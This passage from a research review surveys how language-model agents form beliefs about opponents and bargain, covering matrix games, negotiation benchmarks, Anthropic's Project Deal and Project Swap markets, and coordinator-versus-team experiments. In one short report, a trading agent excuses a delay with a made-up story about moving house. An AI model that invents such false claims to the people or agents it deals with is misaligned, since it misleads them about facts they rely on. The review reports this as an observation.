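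Wang and colleagues then looked for expectations that would explain the players' choices. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, to search for short programs that predicted each player's next move. The best short program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for each Gemini model kept separate counts depending on the previous move, nine in total, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept 27. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models represented their opponents in a more sophisticated way than people did.

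The programs describe the beliefs the language models act on, and the researchers don't claim that the models compute these counts. The programs are sophisticated only in how much of the history they use. All of them are level-1, so they don't allow for the opponent predicting them in turn. This fits the language models' weaker results against bots that learned to predict their moves.

These findings are compatible with those of Sobotka and colleagues. The main matrix-game tests measured how much payoff the open models lost when they had to answer immediately, while the rock-paper-scissors study compared reasoning-capable models with people, who also play far from perfectly. All players also know the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, so they only have to predict moves. Only the three-step task required a model to tell opponents apart by their payoffs, and the open models'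 decoded beliefs were generally least accurate in that task.

### What models assume before the first move

When two agents first meet, they have no history to learn from, so their choices depend on their starting assumptions. There is little direct evidence about what language models assume. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in *Tracking Representations*, the model's first guesses about its opponent, before any reasoning, were almost always poor, and it tended to cooperate early in a game. But it might have cooperated because it expected its opponent to cooperate, or to encourage its opponent to do so.

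In one test, Sobotka and colleagues gave the models a new matrix game without any history. Probes decoded the game's equilibrium strategies from the models' activations with better than chance accuracy, but the models' stated answers were less accurate than giving the same average answer every time. The activations therefore contained some information about how a rational opponent would play, but the test did not establish whether the models expected their opponent to play that way.

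Anand and colleagues found with DeepSeek R1 that two copies of one model may not start with the same expectations. Models from different developers could disagree more, and newer models may behave differently from the ones in these tests. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are older than the models that wrote compatible programs for Overcooked and Yokai. A direct test would be to ask models from several developers to forecast an unknown opponent's first move, then check whether their own first moves were best responses to those forecasts.

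## Bargaining experiments with hidden preferences

In most of the games used to test language models' beliefs, the models knew their opponents' payoffs and only had to predict their moves. Negotiators usually keep their payoffs secret. Each has a *reservation value*, the worst deal it would accept. If a buyer's agent knew the seller's reservation value, it could offer slightly more and keep almost all the gains from the trade. Otherwise it has to guess the value from the seller's offers and messages, which the seller has reason to make misleading.

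### Why some worthwhile trades fail

Suppose a buyer would pay at most $v$ for an item and a seller would accept no less than $c$. Each figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each side knows only its own. A trade is worthwhile whenever $v$ is greater than $c$. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile trade in a situation like this if both sides take part voluntarily and pursue their own interests, and no outsider puts in money.

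Each side gains by exaggerating. A procedure could remove this incentive by charging the buyer the seller's figure and paying the seller the buyer's figure. Each side's report would then affect whether they trade but not the price it gets, so neither would have a reason to lie. But if the buyer reports 70 and the seller reports 50, the buyer pays 50, the seller receives 70, and someone else has to supply the other 20. With these ranges, any procedure that completes every worthwhile trade needs an average subsidy of about 17 per negotiation.

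Now suppose there is no subsidy. Each side secretly names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the buyer names $\tfrac23 v + 8\tfrac13$ and the seller names $\tfrac23 c + 25$. A buyer with a value of 60 offers about 48 and a seller with a value of 40 asks for about 52, so they miss a trade worth 20. In general they trade only if $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 25. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 84% of the possible gains. No procedure without a subsidy does better on average in this example.

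The theorem assumes that both sides exploit their private information as well as they can. Agents that exploit it less could complete more trades, but they would risk getting a smaller share of the gains.

### Why some models get better deals

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five language models from 2025. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products, 400 of which allowed a worthwhile trade. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds.

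The table gives each model's average share of the gains when a worthwhile trade existed, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation value, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up more of its remaining margin per round than any other seller and closed 95.6% of worthwhile deals. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination. A seller that starts high and comes down until the buyer accepts will charge more to buyers who give in early. In completed deals, o3 kept 88.4% of the gains when the buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded fastest, and 67.7% when the buyer was another copy of o3.

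A seller can do this without forming an accurate belief about the buyer's reservation value, because the buyer's concessions determine the price. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did well as a seller, but it opened at an ordinary price, made small concessions, and lost more deals than any other seller. The comparison covers only five models, and no experiment changed one tactic at a time, so it is hard to say how much each tactic contributed. The prompt also advised every model to open aggressively and pace its concessions, so some of the differences may reflect how well the models followed that advice.

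Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in quickly, yet as a buyer it closed only 86.4% of worthwhile deals, the lowest rate of any model, while o3 closed 98.0%. But o3's pressure also led to deals that should not have happened. When o3 was the buyer and no worthwhile trade existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%.

### A counterpart with known payoffs

When two language models negotiate, one may do poorly because it misjudges the other side, uses bad tactics or faces an unusually tough opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called TERMS-Bench to separate these causes by replacing the opponent with a program that has known payoffs and rules.

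The program's type has three parts, all hidden from the model: a reservation value, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. When the program is selling and does not accept an offer, its next price is usually

$$p_k = p_{k-1}-\lambda\,(p_{k-1}-r)+\varepsilon_k ,$$

where $p_{k-1}$ is its last price, $r$ is its reservation value, $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of its remaining margin that it gives up. The fraction is higher if the program is urgent or conciliatory and lower if it is aggressive. It also depends on how the model has been conceding.

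Suppose the program drops its price from 120 to 110. Its reservation value could be 80 with $\lambda=0.25$, or 100 with $\lambda=0.5$. If $\lambda$ stayed the same and there were no noise, the next price would show which is true, because it would be 102.5 in the first case and 105 in the second. Noise and changes in $\lambda$ make the two cases harder to tell apart. This is the same kind of problem as inferring payoffs from an agent whose precision is unknown.

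Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations against a program. No worthwhile deal existed in a third of them, and the program was more urgent than usual in another third. The program had six versions that differed in how strongly it reacted to the model, how noisy its prices were and whether its messages revealed its stance. After each round, the model reported its beliefs about the program's type. The table gives results for eight of the models and for a simple rule that gives up 30% of its remaining margin with each offer.

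| Negotiator | Share of gains | Worthwhile deals closed | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 0.251 |
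| 30% rule | 38.7% | 99.9% | none |

Every model except the much older GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of worthwhile deals, and almost none agreed to a deal when no worthwhile one existed. But their shares of the gains varied widely, so the deal rate is a poor measure of how well they bargained. In a version of the test with business costs, Claude Opus 4.6 earned \$68,592 over 192 scenarios, compared with \$48,776 for the best fixed rule.

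Models with more accurate beliefs did not tend to get better deals. Belief error is the average of a model's errors about reservation value, urgency and stance. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error of all 13 models but came ninth in its share of the gains, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest and came fifth. A model that misjudges the stance but knows the reservation value could still bargain well, so the average may not measure the beliefs that matter most.

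The models also learned little as they negotiated. Every frontier model's belief error stayed level or rose over ten rounds, and errors about stance made up the largest part of it.

### Inference, uncertainty and control

Because Zhang and colleagues knew the program's rules, they could calculate a reference strategy that was close to the best possible and ask why a model fell short of it. They ran the same negotiations with the model in three conditions. In the base condition, it had to infer the type itself. In the posterior condition, the prompt gave it the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to each type, given the offers and messages so far. In the revealed condition, the prompt gave it the true type. If $\bar U$ is the average payoff, the shortfall splits into three parts:

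$$\bar U_{\text{ref}}-\bar U_{\text{base}}=\underbrace{\bar U_{\text{post}}-\bar U_{\text{base}}}_{\text{inference}}+\underbrace{\bar U_{\text{reveal}}-\bar U_{\text{post}}}_{\text{uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\bar U_{\text{ref}}-\bar U_{\text{reveal}}}_{\text{control}} .$$

Suppose a model averages 50 in the base condition, 55 when given the exact probabilities and 70 when told the true type, while the reference strategy averages 80. Of the 30-point shortfall, the model loses 5 because it draws poor conclusions from the evidence, 15 because even the right conclusions leave it unsure of the type, and 10 because it plays badly even when it knows the type.

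| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The negative figure for inference means GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse when it had the exact probabilities. The negative figure for control means Claude Opus 4.7, once it knew the type, did better than the reference strategy, which is only approximate.

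The stronger models gained little from perfect inference about the other side's preferences but a lot from knowing those preferences. One explanation is that a few offers don't reveal much, so even a perfect observer would remain unsure. Another is that a model can use a fact, such as a seller's reservation value of 80, better than a list of probabilities. GPT-5.4 made good use of a correct probability in hide-and-seek, but a rough figure would have been enough in that game. In bargaining, a negotiator has to weigh a higher price against the risk of losing the deal for every type of counterpart it considers possible.

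All 13 models captured a smaller share of the gains, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, when the program's messages reflected its stance than when they did not. The messages never affected the program's offers. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led models to concede too much and hostile ones led to brittle play. The drop was smaller when the researchers based the negotiations on real Amazon products, perhaps because the market price gave the models something firmer to rely on.

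The program has no beliefs about the model's payoffs and doesn't try to mislead the model, so TERMS-Bench tests first-order beliefs against a simpler opponent than another company's agent would be.

### Telling the seller what the buyer wants

A negotiation over several terms can create gains as well as divide them. If a buyer cares most about the warranty and a seller cares most about the price, a good warranty at a high price may suit both. Knowing the other side's priorities should make such trades easier to find and help the informed side get a better deal.

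Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), where two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, model, colour and warranty. Each agent's payoff was a weighted sum over the terms, with weights drawn at random for each trial. A payoff of 0 is as good as walking away, and 1 is the agent's ideal contract. The researchers sometimes gave an agent a summary that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. They ran 100 trials in each condition.

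| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's payoff by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and so less certain. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016.

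These averages leave out negotiations that ended without a deal. If those count as 0, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when the seller is informed, while the buyer's stays at about 0.56.

The sellers had understood the information. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning, and informed agents formed much more accurate beliefs than uninformed ones. To find out what the agents did with these beliefs, the researchers measured two things each time an agent changed its offer. The first was how far it moved towards what it thought the other side wanted:

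$$c=\sum_f \max(0,\;d_f\,\Delta_f).$$

The sum covers every term $f$ whose value to the other side the agent had mentioned in its reasoning. The number $\Delta_f$ is the change in the agent's offer on that term, and $d_f$ is $+1$ if the agent thought the other side wanted more of it and $-1$ if less. The second measure was how far the agent moved towards its own $K$ highest priorities, where $\theta_k$ is its weight on priority $k$:

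$$g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k .$$

Suppose a seller's two priorities are a high price and late delivery. It thinks the buyer wants a lower price, so it cuts the price by 0.1 of the allowed range, which makes $c=0.1$. If it also moves the delivery date later by 0.2 of the range, $g=(-0.1+0.2)/2=0.05$, so it gets something in return. If it only cuts the price, $g=-0.05$.

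When agents made concessions, their own gain $g$ was usually close to zero or negative. A negative value is not always a mistake, because a seller that has asked too much may have to cut its price to get a deal, so comparing conditions is more informative. In the Qwen experiment, sellers and buyers each got the least in return for their concessions when only their own side was informed.

Sellers conceded on other terms as well as price. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the term. A seller that gave up its preferred model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

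Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to plan a trade before every offer by naming something to give and something to ask for in return. With both sides informed, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no closer to efficient. The agents' plans often worked against each other. In one case, the buyer offered a change in the down payment in return for \$7,000 for its old car. The seller replied by offering free accessories if the figure for the old car went back to \$5,000, so although each plan made sense by itself, the agents were working towards different packages.

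As in the matrix games, the models had better information than their actions suggested. In the matrix games, each belief had an obvious best response, but a negotiator has to plan a series of offers and anticipate the replies.

### Does trained helpfulness explain the concessions?

Developers train language models to be helpful to the people they talk to, and a model may extend this helpfulness to the other side of a negotiation. A seller that learns what the buyer wants would then treat that preference as a request. Bergemann and colleagues blame models' weaknesses in bargaining partly on training that rewards agreeableness, and warn against "helpful and agreeable" defaults in competitive settings.

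The car experiment cannot confirm this, because its prompt also encouraged concessions. It told both agents that making a deal was important, that any deal above their reservation value was better than none, and that they should not reject a good deal in pursuit of a perfect one. The reservation value was the agent's payoff from the worst contract it was allowed to sign, so nearly every deal exceeded it. But the prompt also told informed agents to use the other side's critical items as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return.

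General helpfulness also does not explain why Qwen's sellers accommodated buyers while its buyers resisted sellers. The models might have learned from ordinary text that sellers serve customers. DeepSeek-R1's buyers and sellers were both accommodating.

A simple test would call the agents "party A" and "party B" and describe the contract without mentioning a sale. If Qwen's sellers conceded because of their role, the difference between the two sides should shrink. Another test would remove the encouragement to reach a deal. The most direct test would compare the same model before and after helpfulness training, using the same prompt and preference weights. The earlier version might need some training in the negotiation format, but that training would have to avoid teaching it how generous to be.

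Bergemann and colleagues provide evidence that training can create or remove this kind of behaviour, though they did not study helpfulness training. They first trained small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. Every model they tested then increased its share of the gains by at least 15 percentage points, but most closed fewer deals. For the 14-billion-parameter model selling to GPT-4.1, the deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. After reinforcement learning with a reward that depended partly on the model's share of the gains, the deal rate rose to 99.0% and the share fell back to about where it had started.

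They attribute the reversal to the reward. A model earned nothing for the negotiated result if it walked away or if it accepted a deal worse than walking away, so it lost no reward by agreeing. This kind of training could produce an accommodating agent even without rewarding it for being nice.

An agreeable manner may not be a handicap. MIT Sloan reports that ruthless agents did not do best in a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, although many entrants had expected them to. In *PieArena* (2026), which uses cases from business-school negotiation courses, several language agents matched or outperformed top students.

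### When more information leads to greater demands

Newer models do not always concede when they learn the other agent's preferences. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, as agents instructed to maximise their own gains. In one game, two agents exchanged units of two resources. The researchers told both agents either how the other ranked the resources or exactly how much the other valued each one.

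Knowing another agent's exact values helps an agent find trades that benefit both sides, but it also helps the agent work out how much it can demand. Suppose A values a unit of X at 5 and a unit of Y at 95, while B values X at 55 and Y at 45. A has two spare units of X and B has two spare units of Y. If they swap all four, A gains 180 and B gains 20. B could instead offer only one Y for both units of X. B would then gain 65 and A would still gain 85, although their total gain would fall from 200 to 150. If B knew only that A preferred Y, it could not be sure that A would accept.

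The table shows how total gains changed when agents learned exact values instead of rankings. It also covers an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each name one price and cannot revise it.

| Model | Exchange: rankings | Exchange: exact values | Auction: rankings | Auction: exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 92.0% |

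The largest losses were in the auctions, where Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Sellers who knew what buyers could afford asked for more, buyers who knew the sellers' costs offered less, and many offers no longer reached the asking price.

In these auctions, more trades failed when the agents had no private information left. Each side knew how much there was to gain and tried to take too much of it. These failures are closer to Clifton's equilibrium selection problem, as in the game of Chicken, than to the failures in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which result from private information.

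The results differ from those for the car sale, but the experiments also differed, as Cosentino and colleagues used older models, gave them only a rough ranking and sometimes informed only one side. Erdogan and colleagues found that an informed agent could get less than an uninformed one if the uninformed agent made the first offer. How an agent uses information about its partner therefore depends on the model, the instructions and the rules of the negotiation. A principal cannot assume that such information will help its agent, which matters if agents trade for real people, as they did in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026).

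Information helped more reliably when good deals were hard to find. With ten resources to exchange instead of two, exact values led all ten models to make better proposals and raised total gains for nine of them. GPT-6 Sol's gains barely changed.

### Estimating preferences from conversation

Agents seeking a deal everyone can accept usually have to infer each other's preferences. Older negotiating programs used the other side's offers and ignored anything else it said. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to interpret what the other side says and Bayes' rule to combine it with the offers.

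The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about another party. Each hypothesis $h$ gives a weight to every issue and says which options the party prefers. When the party makes an offer $d$ and a statement $z$, the agent updates the probability of each hypothesis:

$$P(h\mid d,z)\;\propto\;P(h)\,P(d\mid h)\,P(z\mid h).$$

To calculate $P(d\mid h)$, the agent assumes that the party gradually lowers its target payoff. An offer is most likely under hypotheses where its payoff to the party is close to the target for that stage. To calculate $P(z\mid h)$, a language model first converts the statement into a simple form, such as "prefers issue $x$". $P(z\mid h)$ is then the weight on issue $x$ under $h$ divided by the total weight on all issues.

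Suppose one hypothesis gives delivery a weight of 0.8 and price a weight of 0.2, another reverses them, and both are equally likely at first. If the party says delivery is important, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.8. If its offer is then half as likely under that hypothesis as under the other, the probability falls to about 0.67.

Konishi and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 agents playing six parties who had to agree on five issues about a new sports facility. Of the 720 possible deals, only 3 were acceptable to all six parties. Another 18 were acceptable to five of them, including the two with a veto. The table covers 500 negotiations for each method, with every party using that method. The error is the average squared difference between the leading party's estimates and the true scores, so lower is better.

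| How agents estimate preferences | All six agree | At least five agree, including both vetoes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | 37% | 76% | none |
| Language model estimates the scores directly | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| Bayes' rule with offers only | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Bayes' rule with offers and statements | 62% | 89% | 159 |

Adding statements to the Bayesian method made the estimates more accurate and raised the rate of full agreement by six percentage points, although an increase of that size could just about be due to chance. The rate of agreement among at least five parties was slightly lower. When only the leading party used the method, statements made almost no difference, with full agreement in 46% of negotiations with statements and 45% without.

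More surprisingly, the language model's direct estimates were almost as accurate on average as the combined method's, but full agreement was only about half as common with the direct estimates. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method did better because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties. A deal that needs everyone's consent can fail if the agents badly misjudge just one party. As in TERMS-Bench, average belief error did not predict results well.

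The method assumes that parties broadly tell the truth. It also treats statements and offers as independent evidence, so a false statement backed by a matching offer would be doubly convincing. A buyer that cared mostly about price could claim to care about delivery, then demand a discount for accepting a late date it did not mind. Konishi and colleagues propose giving less weight to statements that conflict with a party's offers. This would catch careless liars, but not a buyer whose early offers were part of the bluff.

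## Agents acting for different people

In the bargaining experiments, the researchers gave each agent its payoffs, either as numbers or as a list of priorities. An agent that works for a real person has to find out what that person wants, often from one short conversation, and may get it wrong. Anthropic has run two markets in which agents traded real goods for its employees, and in the second it measured how well the agents knew the people they represented.

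### Five minutes to learn a reader's taste

For Project Swap, which Anthropic reported in September 2026, employees at six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away. Each had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Each employee's Claude agent then pitched, haggled and made deals with other people's agents on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

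The participants also ranked ten books. An agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs of books, whereas a random ranking would agree on half. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent that orders 39% of pairs wrongly could still make many bad trades.

Suppose two agents swap books because each thinks the person it acts for would prefer the other's book, and each is right with probability 0.61, independently of the other. Both people gain in 37% of such swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. Real trades may well go better than this, because agents can choose the swaps they are most confident about, and people may hardly care which book they get in some of the pairs. But neither agent would notice a bad swap, since both believe they have made a good one.

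Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. In the TERMS-Bench negotiations, by contrast, the stronger models had information about their own payoffs, and their largest losses came from lacking information about the other side's.

A person's past writing might fill some of the gap. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 product descriptions and a person's reviews of other products. On six datasets from Amazon and the book site Goodreads, it predicted people's choices about as well as a conventional recommendation system trained on around a million interactions, such as ratings and clicks. Combining the text with the interaction data worked better than using either alone. The study scored lists of recommendations instead of pairs,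 so its results are not directly comparable with the 61%.

### Errors that other agents inherit

Suppose a novel is worth either 10 or 0 to an agent's principal, and the agent thinks both are equally likely. If the agent averages the two values, as Harsanyi's players do, it will trade as if the novel were worth 5, giving up a book worth 4 to get it but not a book worth 6. Another agent that watched enough of these choices would correctly infer that the first agent acts on a payoff of 5. But if it took 5 to be the novel's value to the principal, it would be off by 5 whether the true value is 10 or 0, and watching more choices would only make it more confident in the wrong value.

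All of the first agent's partners would make the same mistake, so they couldn't correct it by comparing their beliefs. Reading the agent's prompt wouldn't help either, because the prompt doesn't contain the missing fact. Conditional disclosure of the kind DiGiovanni and Clifton propose would let an agent prove what it has been told, but not that its principal was asked the right questions.

To put this in terms of rankings, let $a$ be the probability that an agent ranks two books as its principal would, and let $r$ be the probability that another agent correctly works out that ranking. If the two kinds of error are independent, the other agent is right about the principal with probability

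$$ar+(1-a)(1-r).$$

With $a=0.61$, the second agent is right 61% of the time if it reads the first agent perfectly, and about 57% of the time if $r=0.8$. Raising $a$ to 0.9 would increase the 57% to 74% with no change in the second agent. A better interview with one person therefore improves the beliefs of every agent that deals with that person's agent. The person may not welcome this if the other agents use what they learn to demand more.

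This limit applies only to evidence that comes through the person's own agent. Another agent that had read the person's published book reviews might know their taste better than their own agent does after five minutes with them.

The error matters if the partner is trying to satisfy both people, or if the principal can cancel the deal after seeing it, because both outcomes depend on the principal's real payoff. To predict whether the first agent will accept a trade, the partner needs only the payoff that agent acts on, which is 5.

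### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an earlier market, which ran for a week in December 2025 with 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee then had an agent with \$100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on Slack, and could not consult the employees once trading began.

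The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over \$4,000.

Stronger agents got better deals. In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for \$2.68 more on average than Haiku and paid \$2.45 less when buying. The median price was only \$12. Anthropic warns that these price differences may be overestimated if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

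Opus may have judged other agents' limits more accurately, but the experiment did not measure that. In one example, an Opus agent asked \$60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for \$65 after several buyers bid against each other. A Haiku agent asked \$40 for the same ruby and came down to \$35. The different opening prices could account for most of that gap, and an agent can open high without any idea of what buyers would pay.

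The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This sample is too small to rule out either an even split or a clear preference for Opus.

*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) attributes the result to people seeing the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That would be true in an ordinary market, but these participants had seen the results of all four runs when they ranked them, without knowing which models had produced them. So the disadvantage was hard to recognise even when people could see the alternatives.

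Instructions made less difference than the model. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively were not significantly more likely to sell, and did not pay less. Their items sold for about \$6 more, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Participants chose their own instructions, so people who asked for aggressive bargaining may have differed in other ways.

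Project Swap provides a better test, because Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But instructions did affect Fish and colleagues' pricing agents, and Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. Instructions can also determine an agent's goals, as in Abels and colleagues' games, even if they have little effect on how well it bargains for them.

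### What the traders told each other

In some conversations that Anthropic published, agents revealed information that a tough negotiator would hide. One agent offered \$3 for a bag of 19 ping-pong balls and added that its principal had allowed it to buy one thing for under \$5. The seller's agent welcomed the offer and did not ask for more in its published reply. Another agent, looking for a bicycle, announced that it had up to \$100 to spend. A seller with a folding bicycle that needed repairs asked for about \$75, and they settled on \$65.

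These cases don't make clear how much the sellers inferred. Every participant had the same \$100 budget, so the second announcement may not have been new information, and the buyer might have been unwilling to pay \$100 for a bicycle in poor condition. But much like Qwen's car sellers, neither seller made obvious use of what it had heard.

Some messages contained false evidence. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one agent excused a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a person on the internet. An agent with furniture to sell could have reasonably but wrongly concluded that the other agent's principal needed furniture.

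Another agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste very well, but it did not know that he had the board and would have much less use for a second. Any agent that studied the buying agent's offers would have concluded that he wanted the board.

The traders in these friendly markets were colleagues who had volunteered and were exchanging unwanted books or spending money from their employer. Some had asked their agents to be nice, and Anthropic says it did not make Project Deal especially competitive. All the agents also ran on Claude models, so an agent that expected others to behave as it would may have been roughly right. Agents working for rival companies, built on different models and with valuable secrets to protect, might disclose less and misjudge each other more. *Project Deal* mainly compares prices, numbers of deals and survey answers,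 so it doesn't show whether an agent that got a good price had correctly estimated the other side's limit.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

When several people share a limited resource, giving each their own agent may leave them worse off as a group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves all the users, with a team in which each agent serves one user. They used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

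- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for using AI models. In one scenario, four researchers want 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.
- Four programmers each want a bug fix merged into shared software before a deadline, and there isn't time to test all the fixes.
- Patients call a fully booked clinic. To see an urgent patient in time, an agent has to move someone else's routine appointment and rebook it.
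- Groups of up to 16 people order food or book a trip together. One person makes a specific request, such as to order only a side dish.

The table gives average scores for two Claude models when team members could send each other messages. In the first two settings, the score is the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. In the clinic, it is how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

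| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software fixes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the person's request about twice as often as the team did. This fits Shah's remark that principals who can coordinate completely might as well deploy one agent. But people with opposing interests may not want to share an agent or tell it everything.

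Without messages, teams on the research budget scored only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But messages did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams scored 81% without direct messages and 69.5% in the matching episodes with them, although the agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes.

### Ignorance or conflicting goals?

When a team of agents replaces a coordinator, each agent starts out knowing only its own user's request and serves only that user, and nobody is responsible for the whole. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of not knowing the other users' requests from the effect of not serving those users. A cleaner test would be to show every agent all the requests at the start, while still assigning each agent to one user.

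The clinic experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of information. In half of its scenarios, a patient's first call contained all the facts about how urgent the case was. In the other half, the facts arrived over two to five calls, some from other people such as relatives, who each had their own agent. The agents had the same goals in both versions.

| Model | Facts together: coordinator | Facts together: team | Facts scattered: coordinator | Facts scattered: team |
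|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Scattering the facts widened the gap between coordinator and team from 4 to 36 percentage points for GPT-5.6-sol, and from almost nothing to 25 points for GPT-5.6-terra. For these two models, most of the team's disadvantage came from the scattering. For Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, the gap was about the same whether or not the facts were scattered.

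Opus 5 agents often didn't act on facts they had. When an Opus 5 team failed a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases, and the agent dealing with the patient had them at its last action in 57%. These agents often booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. When Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent firmer booking instructions and told it to act on what it heard from other callers, the Opus 5 team's score rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. So the team's failure had as much to do with how the agents ranked their options as with what information they had.

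The group orders provide more direct evidence about whether agents know what others want. Across four models, someone sent the special request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of the episodes that ended in an order or booking. But the message had reached that agent's context (the text it works from) by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67% of those episodes. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the message had reached the agent's context, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

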